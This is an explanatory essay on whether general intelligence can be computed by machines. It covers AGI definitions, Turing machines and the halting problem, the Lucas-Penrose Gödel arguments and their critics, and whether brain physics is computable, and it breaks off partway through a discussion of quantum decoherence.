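# Whether Machines Can Compute General Intelligence, and What Follows if the Bets on It Fail

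## What the claim is: general intelligence, computation and its limits

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that can do about as wide a range of cognitive tasks as a human, and about as well. It is the declared goal of much of the artificial intelligence (AI) field. Some computer scientists, philosophers and biologists hold that no computing machine can be an AGI. If they are right, a great deal of money is being spent on trying to build something that cannot exist.

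In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis write that researchers have bet heavily on reaching AGI through machine learning (programs that learn their function from many examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote) and other methods. They warn that AGI may be beyond the reach of machines, and that if it is, AI could go through another bust, a sharp fall in funding and interest after a boom. By their count, it had already gone through two, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s.

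Denning and Lewis are cautious at first about what machines can reach. They close with the much stronger "tantalizing" conclusion that human intelligence is not computable. They base it on a ranking of machines by what each kind can learn, in which no working machine stood on the top two levels. But the absence of such machines in 2019 does not prove that nobody can ever build them, and "not computable" has an exact mathematical meaning. Denning and Lewis also write that intelligence has no scientific definition, which makes their stronger claim hard even to state, because proving that no computer can compute something requires first defining it.

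### How general intelligence became the goal

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the field's first test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong just as often if a machine took the man's place. He expected that by about 2000 a computer could play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

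Turing allowed only digital computers into the game, and he asked whether any imaginable digital computer would do well, not whether existing ones would. This tied the question of machine thought to the limits of digital computation, about which mathematicians already had theorems. The machine had to resemble a person, and people make mistakes. In one of his sample exchanges, the answerer pauses for about 30 seconds over 34957 + 70764 and gives 105621, which is 100 too low.

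The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It proposed that ten men spend two months working from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe each part of learning and intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in a summer. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had.

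The term "artificial general intelligence" came much later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested the new term. The book came out in 2005. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 article. Goertzel has never been completely happy with it, because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general".

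Within about a decade and a half, the phrase had become part of a company's mission. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in its 2018 charter that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In April 2026 its chief executive published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reported that the new statement is less about a future AGI and more about the present and who holds power. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and found the same mission in both.

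### What would count as general

People who use the term AGI disagree about what it means. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while the company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it only as systems "generally smarter than humans". Popular accounts often describe a machine that can solve any problem or learn any task. The top level of Denning and Lewis's ranking is for machines that think, understand, and are conscious, compassionate and sentient. Given such different standards, it is unsurprising that some prominent computer scientists argue that AGI has already arrived, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports.

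An impossibility argument can be sound against one of these definitions and irrelevant to another. Majumdar (2026), in the single-author preprint *The Relativity of AGI*, shows that no machine can "solve any problem", because some problems cannot be solved by any algorithm, however much data it learns from. If the definition covers only some class of problems, its meaning depends on which class is chosen, and the word "any" adds nothing. "Learn any task" fails for a related reason. All learning algorithms have the same expected error when averaged evenly over every possible rule connecting inputs to outputs, so a learner that does well on some rules must do badly on others.

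Neither result rules out general intelligence as OpenAI's charter defines it. No job requires solving every problem, and a system could outperform people at most paid work while failing at the same tasks people fail at. An argument that computation cannot produce consciousness would count against the machines at the top of Denning and Lewis's ranking, but not against the charter definition. An argument that skill requires a living body would challenge a definition based on economically valuable work, much of which people do with their hands. It would not affect the imitation game as a test, because Turing used typed messages to separate physical from intellectual capacities.

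Majumdar objects that "human-level" has no formal baseline, because humans differ in ability, schooling and tools, and no one has fixed the list of tasks or the resources allowed. He proposes that anyone who claims AGI should specify a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a measure of performance and a budget. The same system can then qualify as AGI under one set of probabilities and fail under another, and the proof needs only one task that the system does well and one that it does badly.

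He goes on to claim that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's AGI status, but the mathematics supports a weaker claim. Suppose a system may fail on a share δ of tasks and actually fails on a smaller share f. Mix in a share η of some task that it always fails, and its failure rate becomes (1 − η)f + η. That exceeds δ only when η is greater than (δ − f)/(1 − f). For a system that fails 1 per cent of the time against an allowance of 5 per cent, the mix has to shift by just over 4 per cent, which is small but not arbitrarily small. Any human would lose AGI status in the same way, so the result is a good reason to ask which tasks someone has in mind, but no special reason to doubt machines.

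### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

Anyone who wants to show that no computer could have general intelligence needs an account of everything a computer could do. Mathematicians build this account from functions. A function, such as addition, is a set of input-output pairs in which no input has more than one output. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, defines an algorithm as a finite set of unambiguous instructions, each taking a finite time, that stops with its goal accomplished.

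A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, makes this precise. It has an unlimited tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite set of rules. At each step the machine is in one of finitely many states, and the rules use that state and the symbol under the head to determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. A machine needs only two rules to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. It moves right past each stroke, and when it reaches a blank, it writes a stroke and halts. If it starts at the left end of seven strokes, it stops with eight. A function is computable if some Turing machine gets from each of its inputs to the right output in a finite number of steps.

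Turing pointed out that a single digital computer, with enough storage and speed, can mimic any machine that moves in jumps between distinct states, so a new job needs only a new program. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, is a program that runs on a digital computer. So if no Turing machine can do something, no LLM or data centre can do it either.

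Other mathematicians defined computation without using a tape. Kurt Gödel used general recursive functions, and Alonzo Church used a notation called the lambda calculus. As Rapaport notes, these definitions are logically equivalent to Turing's. Their agreement is a large part of the evidence for the Church-Turing thesis that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following a fixed procedure. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "following a fixed procedure" is an everyday notion that no one can put into a proof. Turing pictured it as a clerk working from a rule book, with unlimited paper and no authority to deviate from the rules.

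The Church-Turing thesis implies half of the Dartmouth conjecture, that a machine can carry out any thinking that comes down to a fixed procedure. The other half, that thinking does come down to such a procedure, is still in dispute. The procedure need not be written by a person. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network without anyone stating the rule they amount to, and Turing already wanted to allow machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. Concluding that a computer could do whatever a brain does requires a stronger premise, the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a computer can simulate any physical process.

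### A problem that no program can solve

Some functions are well defined, but no Turing machine can compute them. Turing found the standard example, the halting function, in 1936. Some programs stop with an answer, and others loop forever. The halting function takes a program and an input and gives "halts" or "loops", and for every such pair one of the two is correct. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops, because a program still running after a year may just be slow.

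Rapaport goes through the proof at length. Its core is short:

1. Suppose that a program H gives the right output for every program and every input.
2. Turn programs into numbers, so that one program can take another as its input. Gödel's method is to number the symbols, raise successive primes to those numbers and multiply. A text whose symbols have the numbers 3, 1, 2 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and factoring 600 gives back 3, 1, 2 in order.
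3. Build a program D out of H. When D receives the number of a program P, it uses H to find out whether P halts on P's own number. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "loops", D stops.
4. Run D on D's own number. If D halts, then H outputs "halts" for this case, and so D loops. If D loops, then H outputs "loops", and so D halts.
5. D halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction. Since D is only H with a few lines added, H cannot exist.

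The proof shows that no single program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. A program could still do this for a particular program, or for a large class of them. The proof also does not show that people can do better than machines. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Anyone who knew whether that program halts would know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have failed to settle in more than 250 years. Using such results to argue that minds can do more than machines requires an added premise about what humans can do, and the dispute over Gödel's theorem is about whether such a premise is true.

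### Uncomputable and intractable

A problem can be computable and still be impossible to solve in practice. Rapaport's example is perfect chess. The complete tree of moves and replies for noughts and crosses fits on one sheet of paper. An algorithm that searched the corresponding tree for chess would play perfectly, but that tree would need more space and time than the universe has. Perfect chess is therefore intractable, meaning that the time and space it needs grow too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to supply them. The halting problem, by contrast, is uncomputable, so even unlimited time and paper would not help. McCarthy and colleagues already knew in 1955 that trying all possible answers in order is inefficient, and they listed a theory of how much time and space calculations need among the things that AI required.

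Computers nevertheless play superb chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and about two decades later DeepMind's AlphaZero reached grandmaster level after, by Denning and Lewis's account, nine hours of playing against itself. They use heuristics, which Rapaport describes as algorithms for a related problem whose solution is good enough for the original one. Proofs that a task is intractable usually concern exact or guaranteed solutions, which humans do not produce either. To count against AGI, such a proof must also show that human-level performance is intractable.

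### Three strengths of the claim

People who call AGI impossible may be making any of three claims. The claim in principle is that no computing machine of any kind could have general intelligence. The claim in practice is that people cannot build or train such a machine, even if one is possible. The claim about present methods is only that today's methods will not produce one, which leaves open whether others could. Each claim implies the ones after it, but not the ones before it. If LLMs keep failing at some task for years, that supports the claim about present methods but is almost no evidence about what a computer could do in principle.

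Rapaport argues only against the claim that computing general intelligence is impossible in principle. He reasons that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could show that thinking is not computable, and no such argument has won general acceptance as the halting proof has. This describes the debate fairly, but the lack of a disproof does not prove that thinking is computable, and a physical discovery about the brain could supply a premise that mathematicians lack. He leaves open whether it is impossible in practice, writing that full human-level cognition is probably at least as complex as chess and that the best engineers can hope for may be something nearly perfect.

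The bust Denning and Lewis describe could happen even if their headline claim is false. Investors who paid for AGI from today's methods would be disappointed if those methods fell short, even if another method succeeded fifty years later. And if AGI were impossible, a bust still might not follow, because machines well short of it might earn enough to satisfy their backers.

The argument from Gödel's theorem is meant to support the claim in principle. The argument that the physics of the brain is not computable is too, but it applies only to digital computers, since it does not rule out a machine that used the same physics. Proofs about learning general intelligence from data mostly rely on intractability, so they support the claim in practice. Those who argue that living minds are too complex to model tend to state their conclusion in principle, but their premises concern what people can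 write down as a model and so support the claim in practice. The argument from skill, the body and meaning is the hardest to place. It is strongest against programs made of explicit rules, the leading method of an earlier period, but some of its defenders, including Denning and Lewis, extend it to every machine that works without people.

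## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The halting proof establishes a limit on every computer but leaves open whether people share that limit. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose have argued that people do not. Both start from two theorems that Gödel published in 1931 and conclude that no computer could match the human mind, even in principle. Lucas reported that almost every mathematical logician he had asked admitted to similar thoughts. Most of the logicians who later worked through the argument in detail have rejected it.

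### The two incompleteness theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which theorems follow mechanically. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can prove false statements.

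The first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has some arithmetical statement it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency. Both hold for very weak systems and for very strong ones. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, notes that Gödel's own proof of the first theorem assumed slightly more than consistency, and that Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption.

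Gödel's proof constructs a sentence that amounts to "this is not provable in F", where F is the system in question. Checking a proof is mechanical, so once statements and proofs have numbers, "F proves statement number n" is a claim about whole numbers, and F can express it. The proof makes a sentence refer to itself by filling a text with itself, which means writing the text's own number in place of a blank x. For example, if "x is even" has the number 88, filling it with itself gives "88 is even". If the text "F does not prove the result of filling text number x with itself" has the number 500, filling it with itself gives the sentence G, "F does not prove the result of filling text number 500 with itself". That result is G, so G is true exactly when F does not prove it.

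Suppose F proves G. Checking the proof is a finite calculation, which F can reproduce, so F also proves the statement "F proves G". This statement is the negation of G, so F is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. F has enough arithmetic to carry out this argument, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G". If a consistent F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do. So a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

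### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues that these theorems refute mechanism, the view that a machine could be a complete model of the mind. His argument runs as follows:

1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting points. The arithmetical statements it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G.
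3. So the machine cannot produce G as true.
4. A rational person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
6. The same reasoning works against any machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

Lucas describes this as a game in which the mechanist first puts forward one definite machine, and Lucas then names something it cannot do. If the mechanist improves the machine, Lucas looks for the Gödel sentence of the new one. A random device inside the machine does not help the mechanist, because it may only choose among steps that the rules already allow.

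Lucas allowed that people might build an artificial mind. If a very complicated system of valves and relays could answer Gödel questions correctly, he said, people should call it a mind and not a machine. This exception does not help anyone hoping to reach AGI with software. A Turing machine can carry out any program that a digital computer can, however complicated, so if Lucas's argument is sound, it covers every such program.

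### The step that fails

Step 4 is wrong as it stands. Gödel's reasoning gives a person only the conditional "if F is consistent, then G is true", and F also proves that conditional. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. To do better than the machine, the person has to know that F is consistent, which the machine cannot prove about itself.

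People have good reason to think that a small, familiar system such as PA is consistent, but not that systems in general are. Koellner's example is PA with the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a simpler example. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, PA can confirm this by a finite check, and PA with the conjecture added is inconsistent. If it is true, the enlarged system contains only truths and is consistent. Finding out whether PA with this one extra axiom is consistent therefore means settling the conjecture.

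Chalmers (1995) writes in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a formal system capturing everything a human mathematician could prove might be as complex as the brain, and that there is no reason to expect people to recognise it as consistent if they saw it. A person might therefore be a machine without being able to find out which one, as Gödel and later Paul Benacerraf (1967) had already concluded.

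Lucas knew that his argument required the mind to be consistent. He granted that nobody can prove this formally from within the system, but replied that a mind can go outside the system and argue informally for its own consistency. He also wrote that a mind must assume it is consistent if thought is to be possible at all. But having to assume consistency is different from knowing it. If well-founded confidence is enough, a machine could have it too, by including its own consistency among the outputs it marks as likely rather than proved.

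A machine can establish from outside that another machine's Gödel sentence is true, which Lucas says only a mind can do. Koellner illustrates this with a ladder of systems. PA does not prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, does. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on upwards. Each system above PA can therefore prove the Gödel sentence of the one below it.

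### A machine that keeps adding its own consistency

An obvious reply to Lucas is to program the machine to add the missing statements. Let F₀ be PA, let F₁ be F₀ plus the axiom "F₀ is consistent", let F₂ be F₁ plus "F₁ is consistent", and so on. A short program can print all these axioms one after another. Call the system with all of them F∞.

F∞ still does not prove its own consistency. Suppose it did. A proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the added axioms and is already a proof in some Fₙ. Since F∞ contains Fₙ, the consistency of F∞ implies the consistency of Fₙ, and Fₙ can derive this. So Fₙ would prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. The programmer can add "F∞ is consistent" as a new axiom and start the process again, but no later system that a program can reach proves its own consistency either.

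Lucas thinks this proves his point, because a mind can always look at the rule that generates the axioms and go one step beyond it. But the person faces the same difficulty as the machine at each step. The later stages need longer and longer ways of counting past infinity, and Chalmers suggests that a stage just complex enough to be beyond the machine may also be beyond the person.

Each step also depends on the starting system. If PA is consistent, so is the system made of PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", because PA does not prove its own consistency. Adding the true statement that this system is consistent produces an inconsistent system, because the statement implies that PA is consistent, which contradicts the false axiom. Early in his paper, Lucas writes that a consistent system proves only truths. This example refutes that claim, and he later recognises such systems and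 calls them unsound. Anyone who wants to keep adding true statements safely must know that the starting system is sound.

### Turing's answer and human error

Turing answered the argument in his 1950 paper, before Lucas made it. He called it the mathematical objection and replied that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that anyone who finds a question a machine cannot answer correctly has scored a "petty triumph" over that one machine, not over all machines at once.

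Lucas answered the last point well. He was asking whether minds and machines are the same, and if a person could beat every machine that anyone specified, no machine would be the same as that person, however trivial the victories. Turing's remark about proof is a stronger objection, because step 4 of Lucas's argument is the assertion that Turing said had not been proved.

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and Putnam objected to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, whereas people reject most statements and give up a contradiction when they notice it. He concluded that human inconsistencies are like a machine's occasional malfunctions, and that a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

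This last claim is too quick. Hartley Rogers had proposed a machine that provisionally adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drops them if they lead to contradictions. Lucas answered that any rule for doing this gives a formal system with its own Gödel sentence. But there may be no program that lists exactly the statements such a machine will keep permanently. Without such a program, no formal system in Lucas's sense corresponds to the machine's settled beliefs, so his version of the argument does not apply to them.

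Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics, sets human error aside in a different way. He writes that his argument concerns what mathematicians can perceive in principle, because their mistakes are correctable, and he treats the view that human mathematics might be fundamentally unsound as a threat to all of science. Even if he is right, the argument is then about an idealised mathematician. Koellner accepts the idealisation for the sake of argument, but points out that an ideal mind in this sense knows every logical truth, and most of those contain more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Penrose concedes that it may not seem unreasonable for actual mathematicians to be computational even if the ideal they strive for is not. He thinks it would then be hard to explain how they get near the ideal. But the machine that the AI field wants to build only has to match actual people.

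### Penrose's versions

Penrose has written that a lecture course on logic at Cambridge in 1952–53 turned him away from a view close to strong AI. He made the argument famous in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and extended it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In both books he uses it as a step towards a proposal about quantum physics in the brain.

In his 1989 book, Penrose adds to Lucas's argument the claim that mathematicians do not defer to rules they could never understand, and that they can reduce each step of a proof to something simple and obvious. He infers that they cannot be running an algorithm too complex for them to understand. The inference fails, because a machine could produce proofs in which every step is obvious, even if the process that finds them is too complicated for anyone to follow.

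In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose states more carefully that human mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. Chalmers accepts this conclusion. It still allows that mathematicians use a sound algorithm but cannot know that it is sound, and Penrose tries to rule this out too. He argues that if a formal system F captured our reasoning, we could see that each of its axioms is true and each of its rules is valid, and so we would know that F is sound.

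Chalmers replies that a program that simulates a brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. There is always a formal system that proves the same statements as such a program, but its rules may be as complicated as the program, so nobody could tell by inspection that they were valid. Penrose answers that such an algorithm is very improbable, though not logically impossible, because it would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such mathematics did not help our remote ancestors survive. He thinks natural selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. Evolution may well have favoured a general capacity, but that alone is no reason to think it is non-computational, and Penrose's claim that the algorithm is improbable does not follow from Gödel's theorem.

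In his review *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman found technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. The main one was that Penrose treated the Gödel sentence as equivalent to omega-consistency, a condition stronger than consistency, when the sentence only follows from that condition. Penrose accepted the correction and replaced omega-consistency with the Gödel sentence in later printings. This did not change the structure of his argument, so its main difficulty remains.

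### "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which does not require anyone to inspect F and see that it is sound. Penrose complained that almost all his critics had missed it. The argument uses "I am F" as shorthand for "F captures every method of mathematical proof available to people".

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so if I am F, then F is sound.
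3. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". If I am F, that assumption is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, and F′ should be able to derive whatever I can derive from that assumption.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

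Chalmers found no obvious flaw of the kind that sinks Lucas's argument. He traced the trouble to step 2, where the speaker claims to know that their own reasoning is sound. The sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" shows what can go wrong with such claims. If Lucas asserted it, his assertion would contradict it, so he cannot consistently assert it, and the sentence is therefore true. Everyone else can see this and consistently assert the sentence, but Lucas cannot. It would be absurd to conclude that other people have a power of insight that Lucas lacks, or that Lucas is a machine. Later writers usually trace the example to *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a short reply to Lucas that dismissed his argument as "a kind of logical conjuring-trick".

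Chalmers adapts a theorem by the logician Martin Löb to prove a formal result of the same kind. It concerns any reasoner that knows arithmetic, can draw consequences and can tell what it believes. Gödel's method produces a sentence G that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe G. If the reasoner believes G, it also believes that it does not believe G. But it can tell that it does believe G, so its beliefs are contradictory. The reasoner can work this out for itself. If it is also certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe G. That conclusion is equivalent to G, so it now believes G and has contradicted itself.

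This proof does not require the reasoner to be a computer. A mind with powers beyond any Turing machine would fall into the same contradiction if it were certain of its own consistency and had no limits on what it could have beliefs about. So the contradiction in Penrose's argument does not show that "I am F" is the false assumption, because the claim to know one's own soundness can produce a contradiction without that assumption.

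Penrose replied that the trouble disappears if the reasoner's official assertions are restricted to sentences of the form "this Turing machine never halts". He described an imaginary reasoner with an oracle, a device that always answers such questions correctly. This reasoner could trust itself completely, because Chalmers's sentence G does not have this form. The example shows that a non-computational reasoner could trust itself about these sentences without paradox, but it is not evidence that mathematicians are such reasoners. A computer with the same confidence in itself would still run into the second incompleteness theorem.

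Later work has focused on the concept of truth that the newer argument needs. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro finds that the argument seems to rely on an unrestricted concept of truth that applies even to statements about truth. Such a concept leads to paradoxes like "this sentence is not true" and makes Penrose's premises inconsistent. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* similarly concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument.

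Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, reconstructs the argument in DTK, a formal system with a consistent, wide-ranging theory of truth, and shows that it is invalid there. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* replies that the two steps Koellner rejects are legitimate when restricted to arithmetical statements, but concedes that the argument remains partly inconclusive. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, show that under certain conditions the mathematics people can know must differ from what any formal system derives. This difference does not imply that people can know more mathematics than a formal system can derive.

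### Gödel's either/or

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a lecture at Brown University on 26 December 1951, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could settle, or both.

Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly what people can prove in principle, and that people can prove only truths. Then F is sound, so by the first theorem there is a truth that F does not prove. People cannot prove it either, and they cannot disprove it, since it is true. So if a machine matches the human mind in mathematics, there are some problems that neither can solve.

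Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that human reason can reach all mathematical truths. He did not think he could prove either belief, but he hoped that a proof of the first would come once someone resolved the paradoxes about truth and similar concepts. Koellner shows that the usual assumptions fall far short of such a proof. He uses a formal theory in which an ideal mind knows all logical truths, draws every consequence of what it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows them. The either/or is provable in this theory. William Reinhardt proved that the theory is also consistent with some Turing machine having the same mathematical output as the ideal mind. Timothy Carlson then proved that the ideal mind could even know that it is some Turing machine. The theory rules out only that the mind knows which machine it is.

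Lucas and the early Penrose openly state no assumptions beyond these, so their conclusion does not follow. An opponent of mechanism would need a further premise about what people can know, and would have to defend it on other grounds.

Gödel's theorems establish that no sound machine can prove all mathematical truths. A machine whose mathematics matched a person's would need to prove them all only if the person could, and nobody has shown that any person can. Gödel himself considered the possibility that the mind is a finite machine that cannot fully understand its own workings. In that case, he said, people would mistake this inability for a sign that their minds are boundless.

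## Whether the physics of the brain can be computed

The main argument that a machine could match people starts from physics, not logic. The brain is a physical system, physical laws govern how it changes, and computers can simulate physical laws. So a computer could simulate a brain closely enough to do whatever the brain does. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the argument but set it out in three steps:

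1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws, in the end those of quantum mechanics, determine how it changes over time.
3. A universal quantum computer can simulate that change to any accuracy, so nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating a brain.

If the argument is sound, AGI is possible in principle, though it could still be impossible in practice. Landgrebe and Smith's main reply is that nobody can obtain the model and starting state the simulation needs. The argument concerns only what a brain does, so it leaves open whether a simulated brain would feel or understand anything.

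### Deutsch's principle

Step 3 needs the physical Church-Turing thesis, not just the original one. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* warns that people often conflate the two.

The best-known version of the physical thesis comes from the physicist David Deutsch's *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). His principle holds that "every finitely realizable physical system", which includes anything that people can experiment on, can be "perfectly simulated by a universal model computing machine operating by finite means". A perfect simulation gives every possible result with the same probability as the real system, so nobody could tell the two apart by experimenting on the outputs. A machine operates by finite means if only a finite part of it moves at each step and a finite rule determines that motion from the state of a finite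 part.

A Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate even Newtonian physics. A classical object can be at any of a continuum of positions, but a Turing machine's possible inputs are only as numerous as the whole numbers. Deutsch showed that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space. For example, it can output a zero with a probability of exactly cos²θ for any angle θ. A Turing machine with a random number generator can only approximate that probability, though to any desired precision.

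A quantum computer cannot solve the halting problem. Deutsch showed that it computes exactly the same functions on whole numbers as a Turing machine, though it can do some tasks faster. If the brain turned out to be a quantum computer, simulating it might take far more computation, but it would still do nothing uncomputable.

Deutsch's principle is a conjecture because mathematics does not determine which physical laws hold. He points out that even addition is computable only because the laws of physics happen to permit devices that add. He compares the principle to the conservation of energy, which no single observation can contradict because it does not specify how to measure energy. Physicists test such principles indirectly, by asking whether well-tested theories obey them. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) adds that a proof would first need a formal statement of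 the physics, and mentions a proposal to make the thesis an axiom of physics. The second law of thermodynamics arose in a similar way, from repeated failure to build perpetual-motion machines.

Deutsch had some evidence for the principle from black-hole thermodynamics. If that theory is right, a system enclosed by a surface of area A has at most exp(Ac³/4ħG) distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light, G is the gravitational constant and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, big enough to hold a brain, the exponent is about 10⁶⁸. The number of states is finite, so Deutsch's computer could in principle simulate the contents perfectly. But he wrote that the question of whether everything in nature obeys the principle "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. Nearly twenty years later, Nielsen still called this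 an unsolved problem that scientists had paid little attention to.

### Close enough and exact

The argument for AGI does not need perfect simulation. *Simulation Quantization* (2014) quotes the weaker principle that a computer can approximate any physical process as accurately as a given case requires. A Turing machine approximates a continuous system by dividing it into small steps, and smaller steps reduce the error.

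Some systems magnify small errors. *Computing over the Reals* gives the example of a coin toss, which is virtually impossible to simulate because the result depends very sensitively on how the coin leaves the hand. A program that cannot predict a particular toss can still easily produce tosses with the same statistics as real ones.

A simulation of a particular person's brain would probably soon start to differ from that person. But if someone could rerun the person's day with slightly different random noise in the neurons, the person would also behave differently, and would be no less intelligent. An AGI has to behave as some capable person might, not predict what a particular person will do. This argument assumes that the simulation's errors disturb thinking no more than the brain's own noise does. That seems likely, but nobody has tested it on a human brain.

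### What uncomputable physics would look like

Deutsch saw no contradiction in a physical law that depends on an uncomputable function. He imagined a device that reports, within a fixed time, whether any given program halts. An ordinary computer could show that the device was faulty by finishing a program that the device had reported would never halt, but no number of checks could prove the device right in every case. Deutsch replied that people trust calculators because they believe the physics behind the design, and could trust this device for the same reason.

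The Zeno machine, described in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), takes half a unit of time for its first step and half as long for each step as for the one before. It would therefore finish infinitely many steps in one unit of time, so it could solve the halting problem by running a program to see whether it ever stopped. Its steps would have to become shorter without limit, which no known device can achieve.

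*Hypercomputation* considers the possibility that nature also contains uncomputable processes that nobody can use. An uncomputable process would matter for AGI only if brains used it, and in that case engineers might be able to use it too. *Artificial General Intelligence, Noncomputability, and Dynamical Systems* sides with Penrose against Turing machines, then suggests that an AGI could use noncomputable physics.

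### Quantum collapse in microtubules

Penrose's Gödel argument led him to look for an uncomputable process in the brain, and he proposed the collapse of quantum states. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two positions at once. When someone measures it, the superposition collapses to one position, and the standard theory gives only the probability of each. Penrose thinks collapse is a physical event that happens without measurement. A mass in two places at once would curve space in two ways, and he argues that this is unstable. He estimates that the superposition lasts about τ = ħ/E, where E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A larger mass or a greater difference makes the collapse faster.

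With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose placed these collapses in microtubules, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin, about 24 nanometres wide, that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, Orch OR (orchestrated objective reduction), many tubulins go into superposition together, and each collapse is a moment of conscious experience. They first set the lifetime of each superposition at 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves of 40 cycles a second. According to *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (McQueen, 2023), this requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in some 20,000 neurons to be in one superposition. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes a later version with a lifetime of 10⁻⁷ seconds, which needs about 10¹⁵ tubulins.

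#### How long a superposition could last

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how quickly interactions with nearby particles would destroy a superposition in the brain. When a water molecule or an ion interacts with an object that is in two places at once, it carries away information about the object's location. The superposition then has no further observable effect on the object, a process physicists call decoherence. About a million sodium ions cross a neuron's membrane when it fires. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, those ions would be on both sides of the membrane at once, and collisions would end the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

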